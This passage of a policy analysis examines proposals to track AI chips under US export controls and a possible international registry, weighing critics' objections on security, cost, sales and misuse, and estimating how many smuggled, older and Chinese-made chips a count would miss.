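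Some export permissions are already conditional. The Gulf sales depend on reporting, and a draft Commerce Department rule described in 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* linked larger orders to heavier checks, with possible site inspections for orders of 200,000 chips or more. Nvidia has gone further on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia can do this quickly and without legislation, but it also sets the standard for passing and loses customers if that standard is strict.

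Conditional permission only works if buyers believe the terms will last. A company that spends money on location checks to receive more chips needs some confidence that the next administration will still allow the exports. The diffusion rule set such terms in January 2025, and the government abandoned it four months later.

### Denial and mutual assurance

An American record of exported chips could be a first step towards an international registry. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure their chips with some form of check, and chipmakers may find it easiest to comply by building one into every model. Data-centre operators would get used to reporting transfers and admitting auditors. BIS would learn how often chips fail to respond even when they have not been diverted, which treaty designers cannot know today. If states later agreed to count chips, they could start with working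 tools and several years of records rather than relying on owners' declarations.

Nuclear inspections are a precedent for one supplier's conditions of sale becoming part of an international system. In the 1950s the United States reserved the right to inspect nuclear material that it supplied to other countries. During the 1960s it handed much of this work over to the IAEA, with the consent of buyers such as Japan.

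The main argument against expecting the same for chips is that a national system has a different purpose from an international one. The United States wants to deny chips to certain countries, so it needs to know whether chips have reached them. An international limit on AI would need mutual assurance, in which each state shows the others that it is keeping to the agreement. These purposes lead to different choices about which chips to count, who sees the results and how openly the checks work.

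If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, Chinese officials would mainly want to know about chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and an American record of exports would leave it out. The record would also miss most Huawei chips, which American officials would want any agreement with China to cover.

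When tracking is used to deny chips to a rival, the records can go to a single government, which may use them to choose targets for investigation or sanctions. Mutual assurance requires that the other side be able to check the evidence too. Even an accurate statement from the US Commerce Department that all American chips are accounted for would not reassure the Chinese government if it could not check the claim.

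The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) benefits if smugglers don't know which chips it can locate or how often it checks. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a check whose software and keys they couldn't examine. If BIS kept part of a mechanism secret for enforcement, that mechanism might need to be replaced before a rival would accept it.

Supporters of national tracking can reply that these are policy choices and that the hardware would be much the same. A chip that signs a challenge from a server in Kuala Lumpur could also sign one from an international inspector. Congress could extend the record to chips in the United States, and other chipmaking states could add theirs. The nuclear precedent supports this reply only in part, because the United States transferred inspections of buyers that were mostly its partners. That transfer did not open American weapons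 plants to Soviet inspectors, and the two rivals needed separate agreements to verify limits on each other.

An intermediate step would be a record shared by the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all have important companies in the supply chain. It could catch transfers that one country misses. But if these countries used it to keep chips from China, it would still be a system of denial, and involving more countries would not make it more acceptable to China.

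Some decisions in the first national rules could make it easier to use tracking in an international regime later. The Commerce Department could record chips by identifiers that every chipmaker can use, publish the checking method while keeping the keys secret, and let owners send the same signed reply to more than one recipient. It could also test the system on American companies' domestic data centres, if Congress removed the obstacles or the companies volunteered. The test would cost little compared with tracking exports, and it would give the United States something to show another government that asked for American chips to be counted too.

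## The case against tracking

Most critics of chip tracking have the Chip Security Act in mind, but much of what they say would also apply to an international registry. Trade groups representing Nvidia and other technology companies say they want smugglers caught, but by other means. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that hardware is the wrong basis for governing AI at home and will stop being a useful one abroad.

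### Backdoors and off switches

Nvidia sets out the security objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025. Its chips run CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, and the company argues that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the means of triggering it could shut chips down, whatever the government that required it had intended. The post compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

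Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and users lost confidence in it.

The post argues against hardwired controls that the user can't refuse. It accepts optional software that the user controls, and it doesn't discuss compulsory reporting of only a chip's location. For that, the chip would send little more than a signature. An attacker who stole one chip's private key could fake that chip's replies, but could not read its data or stop it working. The Clipper Chip is a poor comparison for location reporting because it was designed to give the government access to what people were saying.

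The software that carries the reply is a more plausible target. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites critics who warn that a chip that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. A program that runs on every server and accepts outside updates is worth attacking because one false update could reach all of them. A data centre could reduce this risk by running a single gateway that lets in a random number, lets out a signature and blocks everything else. The gateway would add a little delay, but not enough to disrupt most country-level checks. On-site audits avoid the problem because they need no connection.

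Nvidia's objection is much stronger against a remote off switch, including a licence that a chip must keep renewing. Such a system could do harm even without an attacker. If the licence server wrongly refused one renewal in a thousand, a company with 10,000 chips would lose ten at once, enough to interrupt a training run that used all 10,000.

Ball mainly worries about hardware that inspects what a chip computes. He says this would be "a government-mandated security vulnerability" at the very least, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. He points to the Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks, helped in part by access points that US law had required for police wiretaps. The break-in is good evidence against building in access to content, but weaker evidence against a channel that carries no content.

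Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires none of this, though they sometimes overstate the point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only means that the Act itself doesn't require them, so another law still could.

Some critics therefore expect location checks to lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. They have some evidence. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, originally planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Act left out the second part, but in November 2026 Foster said he would bring it back the following year in a separate bill requiring advanced chips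 to prove they had a licence before they could connect. Location checks don't make an off switch inevitable, because Congress would still have to pass that bill. But they would give the government a working list of chips and a way to communicate with many of them, which would make an off switch easier to introduce.

### Feasibility and cost

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Act. Its president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA (2026)). He also called the mechanisms complex and costly.

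Foster gives a different account of Nvidia, the association's best-known member. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he is qualified to follow such a discussion. But this is one politician's account of conversations about his own bill. He acknowledged that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

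When asked about its tracking software in October, Nvidia sent a statement that authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia was arguing that tracking is unnecessary, but it avoided saying whether tracking is possible.

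Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud companies is better evidence than Foster's recollections. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced the decision in the week its leadership was due to answer questions in Congress about chips that had reached China, so it may not have acted willingly. But companies don't usually impose conditions that they believe their customers can't meet.

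"Potentially infeasible" therefore looks wrong for software checks on recent chips with cooperative owners. "Untested" was fair in March, two months before the general release of Fleet Intelligence, and is still partly fair because Nvidia has published little about the service's accuracy. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, review the methods before Congress requires them. Since a method has to be deployed at scale before it can be tested at scale, such a review could start with the 100,000 or so chips that the service already covers.

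Critics are partly right that smugglers could defeat location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. A virtual private network changes a machine's apparent internet address, so it would defeat a check that relied on addresses. It would not defeat a check that timed the chip's replies, because it cannot speed them up. Added delay only makes a chip look further away, which doesn't help a smuggler but could make an honest Malaysian company look suspicious. The serious weakness is still a stolen private key, which none of these tricks provides.

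A better objection is that location checks may come too late. Avellar and Grunewald favour checks by signal delay but concede that these reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, when a shell company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. By the time anyone noticed that the chips had never replied, the buyer would be gone. A seller could limit the damage by delivering in stages. If a new customer ordered 2,000 chips, the seller might ship 200 and hold the rest until most of those had replied from the right country, though honest customers would then wait longer for their hardware.

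Estimates of the cost of tracking are low, although the industry calls it costly. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates probably differ mostly because they assume different coverage. At CSIS's rate of $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years, which might be enough to cover a few smuggling routes but not the world.

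Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. Nvidia had sold roughly 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so this is $1.25 per chip per year, or about 0.005% of a price of $25,000. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were also the cheapest of the Act's options.

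The complaint about cost is reasonable for new hardware, such as the "on-chip mechanisms" that SIA's statement attacks. Designing a leading AI chip already costs more than $500 million, and major changes take two to three years to go from concept to validation, so the original bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic for anything built into the silicon. But the later versions of the Act give companies a year and let them choose audits or software instead. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the Act, treats this choice as one of the Act's main attractions.

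Neither cost estimate covers the staff needed to follow up on chips that fail to reply. Chips often fail to reply for innocent reasons, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no internet connection. If a rule covered 4 million exported chips and 1% of them missed a monthly check, staff would have 40,000 missed checks to explain every month. A single power cut might account for thousands of these, so there would be fewer separate cases, but the work would probably still cost more than the servers. For sites without a connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the Act's option of periodic audits, which also need staff.

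Critics would rather spend the money on more investigators for BIS, officers stationed in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and better analysis of trade data. This is sensible, but Congress has had years to do it and has not. Ball, a critic of tracking, notes that BIS lacked the funding and computer systems it needed even though its controls had bipartisan support. More officers would also make tracking more useful, because they could use a list of chips that have failed to report to decide which data centres to visit.

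### Lost sales

Foreign companies may prefer chips that don't report to an American server, even if they have nothing to hide. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, makes this argument in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". He accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location and calls many foreign fears about American technology unfounded, but he thinks a government mandate would feed those fears anyway. On his account, the same tracking software could reduce sales more if Congress required it than if Nvidia offered it.

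CSIS supports the argument with two comparisons. After the Clipper Chip, European and Asian firms promoted their alternatives as more private. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they fear American control through its software, but also because of cost and a wish for independence. Both comparisons fit an off switch better than location reporting, since an air force worries that its aircraft won't fly, while a chip that reports its location still computes. Buyers in both cases could also turn to other suppliers. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might gain from tracking, but none of them is a large supplier of AI chips today. The most likely supplier of untracked chips is Huawei, and Chinese manufacturing accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

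Bloomberg Government reported a lack of H200 sales to China, but this doesn't show how location checks would affect sales, because the American terms didn't include them. Suspicion may have contributed, since Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about backdoors the previous summer, but China also has its own reasons to favour domestic chips.

Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud companies will be a better test, because it covers ordinary customers in countries that can freely buy from other suppliers. If many of them leave, Flynn will have been right. The loss may be hard to see while memory shortages limit how many chips the industry can make, because a seller that loses one customer can usually find another. It would appear when supply caught up with demand.

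In June 2026 six companies that support the Act told congressional leaders that better verification would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026), these companies specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, so the Act would create work for them. One of them, GeoComply, helps streaming and betting companies restrict their services to approved places. It had already argued for location checks in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a February report with ASF.

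An interested party can still be right, and CSIS, which is sceptical of mandates, also recommends easier access for buyers who volunteer for verification. Whether tracking raises or lowers total sales depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 chips a year to foreign buyers who need no licence and 20,000 to buyers who do. If tracking drove away 3% of the sales that need no licence, faster approvals would have to raise licensed sales by 15% to make up for it. The maker can't bring about that increase by itself, and the Act only asks the Commerce Department to recommend ways of relaxing controls, so the maker could lose sales in the first year and never gain the extra licensed ones.

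Ball makes a longer-run version of the argument. He thinks China will inevitably build its own supply of advanced chips, and that each new American control gives it more reason to do so. Once it succeeds, controls on American chips will no longer constrain it. But the export ban gives China a far stronger reason than a location check could, so tracking probably adds little to China's motivation.

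### What the holder of a register could do with it

A chip register could reveal an AI developer's plans to its competitors. If a rival saw that a developer would receive 40,000 new chips in March, it could guess when the developer's next model would be ready, and a government could pass the information to a company it favoured. If the register also named each chip's current user, which the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would permit, it would reveal the computing power that developers rent as well as what they own.

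Governments could also use a register against their own citizens. If a chip needs an entry before anyone can legally operate it, an official could delay the entries of a university that employs the government's critics. The register would show officials which organisations could train models without the state's help, though it wouldn't let them read those organisations' work. Ball mentions a proposed "Compute Reserve", which would adjust the world's supply of computing power much as a central bank adjusts the supply of money. Running such a reserve would first require something very like a register.

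Opponents of tracking can also point to controls that have expanded before. In little more than two years, American export controls grew from restrictions on a narrow set of chips for China to the diffusion rule, which applied worldwide. That rule didn't last, which shows that controls can also shrink, but a tracking database would be harder to undo because anyone who had copied it would still have the copy.

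Several designs would reduce these dangers, though each deals with only part of them:

| Design | What it would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its own entries | Foreign officials browsing a list of the world's data centres | Misuse by the state itself |
| Encrypted or hashed entries | International staff, or thieves, reading names and addresses | Misuse by whoever holds the keys; guesses from the number and timing of entries |
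| Several states must approve each search | One state using the register alone | Allies combining against a rival, or one state blocking a search |
| A high size threshold, with old entries deleted | Files on universities and small companies; long histories | Current records of the largest developers |

Shared control is the most promising answer to misuse by one powerful state, but choosing who shares it is difficult. Cryptographers can split a key among five states so that any three together can read an entry. If the five were the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, China would gain no protection, because three of them could easily agree to look at Chinese entries. If the rules instead required both American and Chinese consent, either government could refuse when the missing chips were its own. An agreement could reduce this problem by approving certain searches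 in advance, for instance whenever a chip appeared in two countries at once, and by keeping a search log that every member could read.

A similar problem arises if a regime wants to know what chips compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) describes two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, which aims to let outsiders confirm that a computation followed agreed rules without seeing the private data. If this worked well, inspectors would need to collect much less data. The US Congress seems to have noticed that the subject is sensitive. In March 2026 Flynn complained that the latest version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", and the June version contained no such provision.

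None of these designs stops a government from misusing powers it legitimately holds. Preventing that requires courts, a free press and narrow laws, which are weakest in the countries where misuse is most likely. The size threshold may therefore matter more than the cryptography. A register that began with six large companies, as Belfield suggests, would give a government little new power over its citizens, but one that listed every cluster above 16 H100s, as MIRI's draft requires, would cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

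### Hardware as a proxy for danger

Some critics would oppose even a secure, cheap and well-governed register because they think it would measure the wrong thing. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American university or a contractor for the Chinese military. Its location would not show which. Ball says that thresholds based on a model's training compute failed to catch the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

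Ball accepts that there is "no frontier AI without frontier compute", but he would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems, including how they test and secure them. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. These bodies would examine developers' safety practices and would have little use for the serial numbers of their chips. If Ball is right, a government could locate every AI chip without learning which ones to worry about.

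## How many chips a count would miss

Ball doubts that a complete count of AI chips would show which ones to worry about. A count also probably couldn't be complete. Smugglers divert some chips after a legal sale, makers sold millions before anyone had to record where they went, and Chinese factories produce chips that appear in no American or Taiwanese record. One rough way to judge the size of these gaps is to compare them with the 160,000 H100s that could match Grok 4's training run in 90 days.

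### Known and alleged diversions

The largest American case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with illegally diverting Nvidia-based servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). An intermediary in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and some headlines gave that whole sum as the amount smuggled. About $510 million of servers were allegedly diverted in three weeks of April and May 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Prosecutors say that most of the other servers also went to China, but they give no sum for those.

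The indictment names the three people but not the company, as the case title in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) shows. Super Micro has said it is cooperating with law enforcement (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that, as of March, police had arrested two of the accused and the third was a fugitive. No court had yet tested the charges.

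In an earlier, smaller case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had shut down a network behind exports and attempted exports of $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to a letter from Senator Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China in what appears to be the same case, which led to a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth about $44 million, so much of the $160 million of chips probably never reached China.

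Prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake real-estate company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for sending Nvidia GPUs to China through other countries, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI puts the number at 400 A100s, the generation before the H100. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over server sales worth $390 million. Malaysian customs officers stopped another shipment before it left Kuala Lumpur airport, seizing 72 servers worth $13 million that the sender had declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

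A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a group that traces illicit trade through public records, adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Neither finding proves that any chips were smuggled. Some of the missing 50,000 GPUs may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Bloomberg reported a similar denial from him that November. These denials are hard to reconcile with the plea deal if he meant them generally, but they could still be true of Megaspeed.

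### From cases to a total

The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that, and the plea deal for less than 1%. So almost all of the publicly known total is still alleged, and most of it depends on what happened to two companies' shipments.

Epoch AI discounts the allegations on this list because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, and for Megaspeed, its range starts at zero. It then scales up the result, assuming that journalists and police have found only about a quarter of all diverted chips. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents. Without the discounts, the same detection rate would give about 1.1 million.

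The detection rate is a guess, based partly on how often authorities discover tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, a range that alone would change the estimate eightfold.

Its other method starts from the sellers in China. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which it puts at anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI averages the two methods to get its headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

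The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier modelled smuggling in 2024 alone. Its median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). CNAS assumed two main routes: shell companies that re-export small orders, and front companies that run real cloud businesses and re-export some of the chips they buy. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the listings unreliable.

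The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model into 2025 and also published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's total computing capacity. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), the *Financial Times* took a more direct approach and reviewed contracts for sales in the months after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

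| Estimate | Period | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Model based on reported cases | 140,000 chips; from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS model, projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents; 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Alleged diversions and Chinese resellers | 660,000 H100-equivalents; 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| *Financial Times* | About three months of 2025 | Sales contracts | More than $1 billion |
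| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | Trade records that name a restricted chip | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chinese procurement records | 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

The C4ADS figures are small because the group counted only chips named in a document. Its 50 shipments are worth about 3% as much as the goods that allegedly left in three weeks in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, so they can prove that the trade exists but not how large it is.

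The first three estimates differ less than they seem to. CNAS counts chips, while the headline figures from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are for computing power, and Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models. Counted in chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000, against 136,000 in the CNAS model. This agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed several of the CNAS assumptions about resellers. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

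Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs statistics also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a port on the way from somewhere else, so the gap supports little more than the order of magnitude.

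A much larger figure that has circulated among investors comes from Culper Research, which alleged in May 2026 that China was behind more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing chips. The firm profits if Nvidia's share price falls, and its figure includes sales to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, whose chips may never have left the region.

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 (range 1.5% to 8%) and about a third of China's computing power (range roughly a fifth to more than half). ChinaTalk puts China's total higher, at 2.7 million H100-equivalents, because it includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. The smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total.

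A stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents is enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. But nobody has shown that a single developer holds close to that many smuggled chips. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Orders of that size don't threaten a treaty that limits only the largest runs. They would matter under MIRI's draft, because 250 H100s could exceed its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks under the draft's assumptions.

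### Whether tracking would have caught them

These cases happened without a registry or compulsory location checks, so the table shows only what each method would probably have revealed. The Megaspeed row assumes for the sake of argument that the missing GPUs were diverted.

| Case | Registry | Inspection | Monthly location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Only if someone compared purchases with the buyer's capacity | At the first visit, if inspectors tested the chips | Within a month or two |
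| Florida | At purchase, if it covered American buyers | At the first visit to the company | Unlikely, because the chips were old A100s |
| Megaspeed | When someone compared imports with declared stock | At the first full count | Within a month or two for most of the chips |
| Kuala Lumpur seizure | At the airport, if customs officers could look up the chips | Too late | Too late, because the chips were switched off |

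A registry alone would probably not have exposed the scheme in the Super Micro case. Seller and buyer both report each sale, but prosecutors allege that people on both sides were involved, so the two reports would have matched. A better clue was that the buyer, according to the indictment, had no capacity to store or use the servers it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, which would need a data centre of very roughly 160 megawatts. If the registry had included the data centre's address, an official could have asked the local utility about its power supply, which could have exposed the problem without any new technology.

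Singh and colleagues reported that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers moving labels from the real servers to dummies. An inspector who only read labels might have missed the swap. A dummy server can't sign a random number with a chip's private key, so even a few machines tested this way would have failed at once.

A single visit, even by a government inspector, is also a weak test of where chips will be a month later. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the customer's equipment was properly installed. The customer was in China, according to CNAS.

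Location checks would have been quicker, but still too slow to stop the first shipments. If the servers that allegedly left in late April 2025 had been due to report every month, they would have missed two reports by the end of June, almost nine months before the charges became public. By then the $510 million of servers would have been gone for weeks, so the benefit would have been to stop later orders. This comparison slightly overstates how much sooner location checks would have helped, because BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment.

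Catching chips before they leave depends on the people who ship them. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* therefore proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies, with tagged shipments and digital transport documents. These measures would cover the period when a chip has no power and cannot respond to a signal check. They would also give customs officers in places like Kuala Lumpur a record to compare with the sender's declaration.

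The Florida case exposes a gap in the Chip Security Act, which does not cover chips inside the United States. A registry of exports would not have listed the 400 A100s, because smugglers don't declare their exports. If the registry had included domestic buyers, it would have listed a real-estate company as the owner of 400 data-centre GPUs, which is unusual enough to justify an inquiry.

Tracking would mostly help after the fact with the chips that Chinese universities bought one or two at a time. If an investigator learned a chip's serial number, the registry would show its last lawful holder. With enough of these traces, investigators could see which distributors keep losing chips.

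All of this would give BIS more leads than it has now, and it would need people to investigate them. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had a total budget of $191 million, and that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2026.

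BIS can impose heavy penalties when it does prove a case. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Fortune. The penalty was twice the value of the goods and more than the bureau's 2025 budget. But Applied Materials is a large American company with assets to seize. A shell company that closes after one shipment can ignore a fine, so early detection works better than a larger penalty against such smugglers.

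### Chips sold before tracking begins

Smuggled chips are a small part of what a new registry would miss. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and hardly any buyers had to report where the chips went afterwards.

Every delay makes this stock larger. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 125 million at the end of 2027, when the final rule under the Chip Security Act would be due. The 2026 figure looks about right, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million that year.

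Suppose that every chip sold from January 2028 is tracked from the factory, and that nobody registers any older ones. On the same trend, and ignoring chips that wear out, the untracked share would fall as follows:

| End of year | World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Untracked share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 125 | 100% |
| 2028 | 310 | 40% |
| 2029 | 780 | 16% |
| 2030 | 1,950 | 6% |

It is far from certain that sales will keep growing this fast for four more years, and if they slowed, the old chips' share of total computing power would shrink more slowly. Even if the trend holds, the old chips' 6% share at the end of 2030 would be 125 million H100-equivalents, enough for hundreds of training runs the size of Grok 4's. The table is reassuring if the regime's purpose is to track each country's share of computing power, but it doesn't resolve MIRI's objection to tracking only new chips.

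Old chips eventually go out of use. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though experts disagree about how many, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Buyers lose interest in a chip before it fails. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But the Florida defendants allegedly went to considerable trouble for A100s, which are older than H100s.

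Older chips are also harder to hide in large numbers. If the number of operations per watt keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, a secret data centre full of three-year-old chips will use about four times as much electricity as one with new chips and the same computing power. The extra electricity use makes a large site more likely to be detected through satellite images or power records, but does little to expose a site with a few hundred chips.

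A regime could shrink the uncounted old stock much faster by asking the largest owners to declare their chips. The leading American cloud companies have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Their declarations would be fairly easy to check, because they have auditors, known addresses and suppliers with matching records. That would still leave about 4 million H100-equivalents uncounted, which is 25 times our yardstick. The owners of these chips include most of the resellers and small cloud companies from which chips have gone missing.

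To check smaller owners' declarations against the makers' old sales records, inspectors would need records of deliveries, not just payments. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, while shipments to Singapore were under 2%, according to the timeline by Burke and Benson. An inspector who relied on invoices would look in Singapore for many chips that were never shipped there.

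### Chips made in China

Huawei's chips increasingly don't appear in any record outside China, unlike diverted and old chips, which appear in some maker's records. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The share reaches only 6% even at the edge of the confidence intervals.

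These chips provide less computing power than the same number of Nvidia H100s would. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so users get less performance from the hardware. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

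DeepSeek apparently still wants to use Huawei's chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. By rated speed, 160,000 of these chips equal 80,000 H100s, and they would take about six months to match Grok 4's training run if DeepSeek could use them as efficiently as H100s. The data centre would be one of the most important AI sites in China, but a registry based on American exports would include none of its chips.

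Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are also increasing production. They compete with Huawei for high-bandwidth memory, which is the main limit on Chinese output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the 2026 supply from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If the others turned the remaining 25% into chips at the same rate as Huawei, they would make roughly 80,000, plus whatever their own stockpiles allow.

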